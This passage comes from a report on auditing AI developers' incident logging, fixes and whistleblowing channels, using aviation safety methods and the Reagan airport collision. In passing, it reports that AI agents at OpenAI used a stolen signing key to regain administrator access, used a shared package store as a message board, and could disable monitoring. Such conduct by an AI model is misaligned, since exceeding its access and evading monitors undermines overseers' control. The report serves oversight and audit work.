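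An auditor of an AI developer can apply the same method to a sample of 20 corrective actions that staff closed at least three months ago, weighted towards serious incidents. For each action, the auditor checks the original cause, confirms that the change is still in place, tests it and looks for similar events since. The sample should include fixes for minor events that keep recurring, as the clogged filters did.

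Several signs suggest that staff have closed an action too early:

- The evidence is a plan, a new ticket or a message that someone "will" do the work.
- The only action was training or a reminder, although the analysis found a technical fault.
- The person who made the fix also decided that it worked.
- Staff fixed one environment and did not check others with the same fault.
- Staff removed the fault but not what the agents had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found a stolen signing key and code for using it in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access.
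- The entry claims that "all" systems are fixed, but nobody compared them with a complete list. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the research model's family. On July 29, the company found another version and shut it down.

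## Testing the channels for staff who raise concerns

A speak-up channel lets staff raise a safety concern outside their line of management, often anonymously. An engineer might use one if they warn a manager that agents in a test can reach the internet and are told the release date can't move. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly emailed executives about poor monitoring got a similar answer. A channel to the board would have given them someone else to tell.

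An anonymous reporting channel helps much less when staff don't realise that an event is dangerous. If that is why OpenAI's late-May observation was not escalated further, a channel would probably have made no difference, because people rarely file anonymous reports about things that seem harmless. Training and clear logging rules are better remedies for that problem.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let certain employees report concerns anonymously within the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee every month on the investigation and any action taken in response. It must also send quarterly summaries to officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Every year, it must give staff written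 notice of their rights and have them acknowledge it.

Only "covered employees" have the right to use this channel, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this definition ambiguous and says the law covers only employment contracts under California law. A researcher who trains models might not qualify, and a contractor who reads transcripts probably wouldn't. The legislature's summary, which CalMatters reproduces, also limits the channel to violations of the Act and to specific, substantial dangers to the public from a catastrophic risk. A message board that had harmed nobody might not fall into either category. A company that wants to hear about near misses therefore has to open its channel to more people and more subjects than the law requires.

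In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive requires most companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It protects contractors, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees, and people may report to an authority without telling the company first. Since August 2, 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

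The AI Office opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can use it to report suspected breaches by developers of general-purpose models, anonymously and in any official EU language, and the office can reply through a secure inbox. Staff who distrust their company's channel can use this tool instead, but the office can act only on matters the AI Act covers.

### What the companies' policies cover

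OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the fullest that any leading developer has published. Anthropic has published a narrower policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google DeepMind had no public policy of its own in November 2025 and relied on Google's code of conduct and internal policies.

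The Anthropic column below is based on *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders and campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Google DeepMind column gives the company's own survey answers, from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
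|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Employees, interns, agents and contractors | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners and suppliers, some with fewer channels |
| Subjects | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the RSP | Breaches of law or the safety framework, other safety concerns, pressure to lower standards, and misleading outsiders |
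| Who handles reports | Compliance, with experts and other teams | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer | A function that can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts |
| Retaliation | Prohibited, with a possible check 30 to 45 days after some cases close | Prohibited, with a promise to monitor and review compliance | Prohibited, with set penalties and a procedure for investigating claims |

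OpenAI's policy treats misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, it sets no time limits and promises only to tell the person when the review ends. The review "is not considered a formal investigation in nature" and aims to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. An engineer who objected to the advice of June 27 might therefore have learned only that the right people had made the decision. The review could still have been useful if it gave those people facts they lacked, such as how long agents had been using the message board.

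The wording could also discourage contractors from reporting to OpenAI. In a footnote, OpenAI tells them to go to their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The footnote is attached to the rules on misconduct, but a contractor who sees an agent leaving notes might reasonably think it applies, since no OpenAI employee is involved. OpenAI would then depend on the contractor's employer to pass on the warning.

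At Anthropic, the officer who receives reports of breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy is also responsible for the policy, and the alternative recipient is another executive. So an auditor should check whether staff can take a complaint about either of them to a board director.

xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that its policy was private and that the only concerns it explicitly covered were violations of law. Most unexpected agent behaviour would fall outside it.

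### Independent assessments and the companies' replies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine developers' policies out of 10. Anthropic received 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and none of the other five scored above 1.0. All nine received zero on monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation and on measuring whether the channel works.

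These scores come from published policies and survey answers, and some look wrong. OpenAI scored zero on whether investigators and an anonymous reporter can write to each other, although its policy explicitly offers this. It had scored 10 on the same item in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). A company can also have a good policy and still treat its critics harshly. Meta more than doubled its score in a year, but the 2026 index describes an arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her critical memoir, with fines of $50,000 for each breach. Meta had sought the ruling under a non-disparagement agreement.

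AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's new policy at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance, because lawyers who handle reports have a duty to protect the company. But AIWI found no evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, and no right to appeal. The policy also lacks explicit commitments to SB 53's monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors and annual notices. OpenAI may do these things without mentioning them in the policy, so an auditor should ask to see the updates.

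OpenAI told AIWI that it had been revising the policy before it received the recommendations. Another company, which The Information does not name, responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. The Information also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. That concern is reasonable for disclosures to the press, but much weaker for a report to the company's own board.

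### Sending test reports

The simplest test is to send test reports through the channel and see what happens. The auditors should announce that they will do this during the quarter, without revealing which reports are tests. Unannounced tests could lead investigators to question an innocent person, and staff who later learned of them might trust the channel less. The auditors also need written permission, because policies such as OpenAI's do not protect people who knowingly make false reports.

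| Test report | How it arrives | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are leaving messages in folder names | Anonymous web form, on a Saturday | Someone who understands agents reads it and asks a useful question |
| "The new tests aren't safe" | A contractor's own phone | The reply asks for details and does not close the case |
| The head of Compliance buried a complaint | Telephone line | A director receives it, and the head of Compliance cannot open the file |
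| A manager removed a bad result from a safety report | A former employee's home computer | The case goes to someone outside that manager's team |

Each test report contains a code that the auditors reveal once the report reaches the right person, before anyone starts an investigation. The contractor's test should use a real contractor's equipment and access rights, because a link that works on the company's network may fail outside it. The auditors should ask contractors' employers whether their rules or confidentiality agreements discourage staff from using the channel.

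Staff may handle reports unusually well when they expect a test, so the auditors should compare the test results with real cases. If Compliance answered test reports within a day but took nine days on average to answer real ones from the same quarter, the channel can work well but usually doesn't.

### Following real concerns to an outcome

For real cases, the auditors read the file from the first message to the last action. Suppose staff raised 24 safety concerns that the company closed during the year:

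| Outcome in the file | Concerns |
|---|---|
| The company changed something, and the change exists | 7 |
| Decision-makers considered the concern and kept their decision, with written reasons | 8 |
| Compliance told the person that the right people were aware | 6 |
| No outcome | 3 |

The second row can be a good result, since people who raise concerns are sometimes wrong. For the third row, the auditors should investigate further to check whether the "right people" had the facts in the report, because a manager can know about an agent's odd behaviour without knowing that it has continued for a month.

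Auditors can also use the files to check whether the company met its legal duties. If a concern under SB 53 stayed open for 130 days, the person who raised it should have received four monthly updates, so a file with one update and a closing message is missing three. The auditors should then look for the concern in the quarterly papers for directors and confirm that nobody accused in it received those papers.

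Next, the auditors compare the concerns with the incident register. If ten of the 24 concerns describe events that meet the company's definition of an incident or near miss, but only six of those events are in the register, four entries are missing. Compliance may have left them out to protect the people who reported them. It would be better to log each event without its source, or to find it again in the server logs and cite those.

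Auditors should also start from each serious incident in the register and check whether anyone raised a related concern beforehand, including in chat messages, emails to executives or meetings. A concern counts even if it never reached the official channel.

### Checking for retaliation

Staff have reason to worry about retaliation. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that these staff could lose valuable future payouts. AIWI cites US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) figures in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. This is a share of retaliation cases, not of internal reporters, and most retaliation would fall on internal reporters anyway because most people tell their employer first. AIWI reports that 75% of people in successful SEC cases did so. The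 difference between the two percentages suggests that internal reporters face a higher risk, but they describe different groups of people.

Auditors can compare people who reported concerns under their own names with similar colleagues who did not. They might match each of 20 reporters with three colleagues who have the same job and grade and similar pay, length of service and performance ratings. The ratings must date from before the report, because a poor rating given afterwards may be retaliation.

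| Within 12 months of the report | 20 reporters | 60 similar colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Left the company | 6 (30%) | 9 (15%) |
| Lost responsibility for a project or team | 5 (25%) | 6 (10%) |

Reporters left at twice the rate of their colleagues, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight. The same figure for the gap in lost responsibility is about one in ten. The auditors can't multiply these odds, because someone who loses a project is more likely to leave. Some reporters may already have been unhappy and planning to go. The comparison is therefore a reason to read the 20 personnel files and look for explanations that managers wrote only after the employee raised a concern.

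The auditors should make the same comparison for pay, over at least one full pay review. If someone raises a concern in February and the company sets pay in November, a check 45 days after the case closes may find nothing wrong. OpenAI's policy also says only that the company "may" contact the person, so the auditors should count how often it did.

It is hard to tell from timing alone whether an individual departure was retaliation. According to the 2026 index, a former Google employee in London claimed that the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager, and a judge dismissed her claims. An auditor who counted every departure after a report as retaliation would have included her case.

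### Why a quiet channel can mean safety or fear

A channel that receives one report a year might belong to a company where managers solve problems early, or to one where everyone is afraid. An anonymous survey can help tell these apart, especially if it asks about events before it asks about feelings. In this example, two teams have made equal use of the channel:

| In the past year | Team A | Team B |
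|---|---|---|
| Staff who answered | 80 | 80 |
| Saw an agent act outside its task | 4 | 32 |
| Told someone about it | 4 | 12 |
| Used the speak-up channel | 1 | 1 |

Twenty people in Team B saw something they could have reported and told nobody. If 15 of them stayed silent because they thought it was normal, they need training more than a hotline. Training won't help the other five if they feared the consequences of reporting. A survey with only the question "Did you have a safety concern?" would have missed the 15, because they didn't think there was anything to be concerned about.

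The Future of Life Institute suggests that at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. If 60% of staff respond to a survey and 85% of those agree, the share of all staff who agree could be anywhere from 51% to 91%, and frightened people may be the least likely to respond.

Auditors can use interviews to help explain the numbers. They can describe an event, such as agents sharing passwords, and ask what the staff member would do next. Someone who says "I'd fix it and carry on" may not recognise the event as an incident. Someone who asks whether their manager would find out probably does recognise it, but may be afraid to report it.

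Nuclear regulators have long experience with such interviews. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects plants to maintain a "safety-conscious work environment", in which workers feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. When its inspectors periodically review how a plant finds and fixes problems, they interview workers about this and examine the plant's programme for handling employee concerns. In 2016, the regulator sent a public "chilling effect letter" to the owner of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee after finding that operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns. The regulator did not have to wait for an accident or prove that a manager had punished someone. An AI developer's internal auditors could similarly report fear in a team as a finding in its own right.

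Staff may not understand or trust the channels a company gives them for raising concerns, as a review of Boeing found. Congress ordered the expert review of Boeing's safety culture after the two 737 MAX crashes. The panel held more than 250 interviews and studied seven surveys, and reported in February 2024 that senior managers and other staff saw that culture very differently. Many employees were unsure which reporting system to use and when, and some doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the management of engineers who act on the aviation regulator's behalf, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

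AI developers risk the same confusion as Boeing. OpenAI lists seven routes for reporting misconduct, and the Future of Life Institute gives full marks for having several. Having several routes helps if they all lead to the same case system. Otherwise, HR, Security and Legal may each hold one report about the same manager and see no pattern. The auditors should ask a few dozen employees which route they would use, then send a test report through each of the most popular ones.

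### Protecting reporters from the audit

An audit of the channel can expose the people the channel is meant to protect. If the auditors ask HR for the pay records of 20 named employees, HR staff may guess that those employees raised concerns. The auditors should request records for whole departments and find the relevant employees themselves. When they need to interview someone who raised a concern, they should also interview several colleagues, so that the person can't be identified from a calendar entry.

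The main danger in the written report is that details about small groups can identify staff. "A night-shift evaluator raised a concern about an agent" identifies the person if only two people work that shift. The auditors might publish no figures for groups of fewer than ten, but readers can sometimes work out a small group's figures from those for larger groups. Suppose the report states that 30 of 50 evaluation staff feel free to speak up, and that 29 of the 46 on the day shift do. A manager can subtract and learn that only one of the four night staff does. The auditors should check the difference between any two published groups as well as the groups themselves. A unanimous answer also reveals what each person said, whatever the size of the group, as when all 12 members of a team say that they distrust their manager.

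Directors need enough detail to act on a concern, but that detail can identify the person who raised it. The auditors could describe the unsafe practice fully and leave out who noticed it, when and from where. If the facts alone would identify the person, the auditors should ask that person before telling the board, unless someone is in immediate danger.

The case files need access logs, which the auditors should compare with a list of people who had a reason to open each file. Someone outside the reporter's line of management should review the logs, since they show which cases attract interest. The auditors should also keep the files off any system that the company's AI agents can reach. OpenAI's agents read stored secrets in July, and they could have read a reporter's name just as easily if it had been stored in the same place.

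## Rating the whole process with aviation's method

The tests so far give an auditor a capture rate and a list of late escalations and unfinished fixes, among other findings. The board will also want to know how well the process works as a whole. Aviation regulators assess this for an airline's safety management system, the processes it must have for managing risk. They rate each part of the system on a scale that gives little credit for documents alone.

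### The four components

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international standard in *Annex 19*, which divides a safety management system into four components. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Component | At an airline | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | Executives set safety goals and name who is responsible for them | The board approves an incident policy that names who may stop a run |
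| Safety risk management | Staff assess a new route before the first flight | Engineers work out how agents might leave a test environment before the test starts |
| Safety assurance | Analysts check recorded flights for dangerous landings | Auditors compare the incident register with server logs |
| Safety promotion | Pilots learn from other crews' mistakes | On-call staff study alerts that colleagues wrongly dismissed |

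The components contain twelve elements, and according to ICAO all of them apply whatever the organisation's size or complexity.

In the United States, the rule is Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted it for airlines in 2015, and the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended it to other companies that design, make or fly aircraft. Most of an incident audit falls under Part 5's safety assurance component, which requires companies to audit their operations, investigate incidents and give staff a confidential way to report hazards "without concern of reprisal" (as reproduced by CustomsMobile). A company that finds a hazard must also tell others involved who could address it.

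### From documents to performance

Part 5 lets each company design many of its own processes, so checking documents is a weak test. An inspector could read an excellent manual and approve a reporting system that no pilot has ever used. Regulators have therefore moved towards judging how well a system performs. The Safety Management International Collaboration Group (SM ICG), a group of aviation authorities, publishes a set of questions for this purpose. Its *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool v2* (2019) covers both compliance and performance.

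Aviation authorities commonly use four levels, and an auditor can apply them to any step in handling incidents. The evidence below is for logging.

| Level | What it means | Evidence for logging |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The company has documented the process | An approved policy that tells staff which events to log |
| Suitable | The process fits the company's size, work and risks | Definitions that cover training runs and near misses, and a form that contractors can open |
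| Operating | People use the process and it produces results | Recent entries from every team that runs agents |
| Effective | The process achieves its purpose | A high capture rate, estimated from independent records |

The auditor assesses the levels in order and stops at the first one without enough evidence. A company whose policy doesn't cover training runs stays at Present, even if staff log every product incident within an hour. The Suitable level also keeps the scale from favouring large companies. A developer with 40 staff may not need an incident committee, but it still needs someone who can stop a training run, including at weekends.

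The scale can undervalue informal habits. If engineers in a small team always tell one another about odd behaviour, they may catch more problems than a large company with a thick manual. The auditor should describe such a habit in words but not raise the level for it, because it may disappear when two people leave.

### How aviation gets people to report

Airlines depend heavily on crews to report their own mistakes, so several schemes protect people who do. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a final accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the main American schemes.

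The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it to keep reporters' identities confidential, and the FAA's own rules bar it from using the reports in enforcement. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send reports. Specialists warn the organisations concerned about urgent hazards, combine reports of the same event, remove identifying details and put the result in a public database.

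Airlines also run their own schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs. Each report goes to a committee with members from management, the union and the safety regulator. The airline cannot discipline anyone on the basis of an accepted report, but the committee rejects reports that appear to involve gross negligence, crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, and a separate arrangement links pilots' and controllers' reports of the same event.

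EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots and other listed aviation staff to report certain occurrences within 72 hours, and requires their organisation to tell the national authority within 72 hours of learning of them. If the organisation's analysis finds a safety risk, the organisation must send preliminary results within 30 days of the staff member's report and should normally send final results within three months. Under the EU's AI Code of Practice, the deadline for a final report instead runs from the day the developer resolves the incident, so a developer can postpone the report by leaving the case open.

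The regulation also contains a "just culture" rule. Employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but the rule does not protect wilful misconduct or gross negligence. An auditor can test whether an employer follows such a rule by sampling accepted reports and checking whether the reporter later lost pay, duties or a job because of the event.

Protection from punishment doesn't guarantee reports. US Army helicopter crews near Washington told investigators that they felt comfortable raising safety concerns, but pilots in the brigade filed no operational hazard reports in the year before one of its helicopters hit an airliner. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites research on other reasons pilots stay silent, including the effort of filing a report and doubt that anything will change. The NTSB, which Homendy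 chairs, recommended that the Army survey its pilots to find out which reasons applied.

### What flight recordings add

Crews cannot report what they do not notice, so many airlines also analyse recordings from ordinary flights. Software searches the data for events such as steep descents and collision warnings, and analysts can then check whether the crew filed a report. An auditor of an AI developer makes the same comparison between agent logs and the incident register.

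The Army did not analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety. After the accident, the FAA examined radar tracks from the 13 months to January 30, 2025. On the part of a helicopter route where the collision happened, 260 of 523 flights had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The Army battalion that regularly flew in the area had no hazard reports on file about the routes. Some crews may not have known they were too high, because altimeter errors within normal tolerances could hide it.

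Recordings have gaps too. Airliners carry a system that can instruct pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, but it gives no such commands below about 900 feet. PSA Airlines, whose plane was in the collision, required pilots to report these commands, so they did not have to report conflicts below that height. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. A national programme's pooled airline safety data had shown some risk from helicopters further from the airport, but the commands could not reveal it near the runway. An AI developer would have a similar gap if its monitors ignored network activity during hacking tests. An auditor should ask for a list of every place where a monitor is switched off or less sensitive.

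### The near misses at Reagan airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. Pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls between planes and helicopters there for years.

| Source | Period | Close encounters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Radar data | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
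| Radar data, closest cases | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically |
| Pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

Not all of the 15,214 encounters were near misses. Many may have been legal, because a helicopter pilot who could see a plane was allowed to pass close to it, and the radar data do not record who had permission. The two figures of 85 match by coincidence. The closest radar cases averaged about 26 a year and pilots' reports about 18, but dividing one by the other would not give a capture rate, because the periods differ, some reports may concern aircraft that were farther apart, and nobody has published which reports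 match which radar cases.

Even so, the FAA had plenty of evidence. One of its automated systems flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions. According to Homendy, the reviews were subjective and focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and reviewers did not normally look for voluntary reports. An AI developer could make the same mistake by closing an alert because the agent had permission to use a tool, without checking how close the agent came to harming someone.

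Comparing the airport with others could have been falsely reassuring. It had 13.9 commands to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. The average covers all kinds of conflict, so it is little help in judging the risk from helicopters crossing one runway's approach path. The system also gave no such commands at the height where the aircraft collided.

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, controllers in a working group at the control tower proposed moving or removing the section of helicopter route beside the airport. Neither happened, and members recalled that senior managers did not explain why. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger areas as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term only for places on the ground.

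The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause, along with the position of the route, the failure to review routes and data, and heavy reliance on pilots seeing one another. The NTSB also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the plane, the tower team's workload, and the Army's failure to warn pilots about altimeter errors.

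The FAA's air traffic branch had a well-documented safety policy throughout. But Price (2026) points out in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the FAA asked the companies it regulates to share hazard information with outsiders, but did not ask this branch to do the same. Many helicopter operators therefore did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

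The NTSB did not use the four-level scale, so these ratings are based on the evidence it published. Controllers filed 520 voluntary reports of all kinds in under 13 years, so their reporting was at least Operating. The FAA's process for turning reports into action was not Effective. The Army's reporting system for pilots was Present but barely used. The NTSB described it as "formally established but not functionally embedded in routine operations".

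An auditor at an AI developer should therefore track proposals as well as incidents. For each safety change that engineers requested in the past two years, the auditor can record who made the decision, what reason they gave and whether the engineers heard that reason.

### Rating an invented AI developer

Suppose auditors rate six parts of a developer's incident process. The capture rate comes from the earlier example of matching the register with other records, and the kappa comes from the example of regrading events blind.

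| Part | What the auditors found | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The policy covers all environments and every team makes entries, but the capture rate is 41% | Operating |
| Grading | Written criteria exist, but two blind reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.52 and disagreed mainly about training runs | Present |
| Escalation | All 11 severe or planted alerts passed the tracing test, as did 13 of 14 others | Effective |
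| Notification | The company filed both its reports on time, but did not properly explain 9 of 28 decisions not to report | Operating |
| Repair | Of 20 closed fixes, 18 were still in place and passed a new test | Effective |
| Speak-up | Employees' test reports reached the right people, but contractors could not open the form | Present |

The company needs a target for each part before the auditors start, or managers may argue afterwards that whatever they achieved was enough. No accepted target exists for AI developers. Suppose the board chose a capture rate of 80%. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 41% runs from 31% to 62%, so logging misses the target even at the top of the range. A target of 60% would fall inside the interval, so the auditors could not be as sure that logging missed it. Hospitals captured between 35% and 51% of harm events in the 2025 US review,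 so 41% is not unusual, but it could still be inadequate.

The kappa of 0.52 measures agreement between reviewers, so it helps show whether the criteria are suitable, not whether staff apply them. It is also a rough estimate. The auditors chose Present because nine of the 12 disputed events came from training runs, where the criteria were evidently unclear. If the disputes had been spread evenly, the auditors could have defended a rating of Suitable.

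Converting the levels to points from 1 to 4 and averaging them can hide a serious gap. This company would score 16 out of 24, an average of 2.7, which is close to Operating. If it rewrote its grading criteria and gave contractors access to the form, both parts would rise to Suitable and the average would reach 3.0, even though the register would still be missing more than half of the events.

Good documents cannot make up for those missing events because the later steps mostly act on what staff have logged. This company logs about 41 of every 100 events. If 90% of those get a lasting fix, as in the auditors' sample, that makes about 37 lasting fixes per 100 events. Perfect repairs would raise the number only to 41, while raising the capture rate to 80% with the same quality of repair would bring it to 72. Across the confidence interval for the capture rate, the 37 could be anything from 28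 to 56. The calculation is simplified, since engineers sometimes fix a fault without logging it and one fix may prevent several kinds of event.

A better rule caps the overall rating at the lower of the logging and grading ratings, because the other parts depend on both. This company is therefore rated Present. Clearer criteria that staff actually use could raise it to Operating, but it could not reach Effective without capturing far more events.

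Managers may object that this ignores excellent work on escalation and repair, so the board should see all six ratings, with a note that "Effective" for escalation covers only warnings that a person or monitor recorded. The auditors should also rate the capture of serious events separately if they have enough of them.

The levels depend on judgement, so two auditors should rate each part separately before they compare ratings. If one chooses Suitable and the other Effective, they probably relied on different evidence. If they cannot settle the disagreement, they should report it to the board.

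### What AI developers can copy

The four components and the four levels carry over with little change because they describe how any organisation manages risk. Comparing recordings with reports may work even better for AI, because an agent's transcript can include its reasoning, while a flight recorder does not capture a pilot's. But pilots cannot normally rewrite flight data, whereas OpenAI has reported that its agents could disable monitoring, so the comparison needs at least one set of logs that agents cannot change.

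Voluntary reporting will probably find a smaller share of events at an AI developer than at an airline. A pilot who flies too close to another aircraft is there when it happens and may be frightened. When an agent breaks into a server at night, the engineer responsible for the run may be asleep and may never read the transcript. Developers should therefore rely more than airlines do on searching logs, and use staff reports mainly for things that logs show poorly, such as pressure to skip a test.

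Aviation also has several advantages that AI developers would have to replace:

- **Shared event types.** The FAA counts an approach within 500 feet as a near midair collision if a collision was possible. AI has no equivalent distance, but developers could agree on events that logs can show, such as an agent using a password nobody gave it. Aviation's own definitions are incomplete. The NTSB found no standard measure of when aircraft are "too close" and asked the FAA to create one.
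- **Licensed staff.** Pilots can lose their licences, so protection from enforcement is worth a lot to them. AI engineers have no licence to protect and are more likely to fear for their jobs, shares or projects. A developer could promise in writing not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report, with exceptions like those in the airline programmes.
- **A neutral recipient.** AI developers have no equivalent of NASA. The Frontier Model Forum lets its members share information, but it is an industry body. An independent organisation could receive reports from several developers and remove names, as NASA does.
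- **Decades of data.** Flying changes slowly enough for analysts to compare one year with the next. A new model may behave so differently from the last one that an old rate of incidents means little. Developers should compare models on the same tests, and keep old transcripts so that they can search them again whenever they discover a new kind of event.

Confidentiality will be the hardest of these to reproduce. The US programme that pools airline safety data had more than 250 participants in 2024, including 45 airlines, so an anonymous report could have come from many of them. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If an anonymous report had said that agents used a shared package store as a message board, readers could have identified OpenAI as the likely source as soon as the company's first account came out. To protect the source, an independent recipient might have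 to publish only the method and the fix, wait until several developers had reported something similar, or warn the other developers privately.
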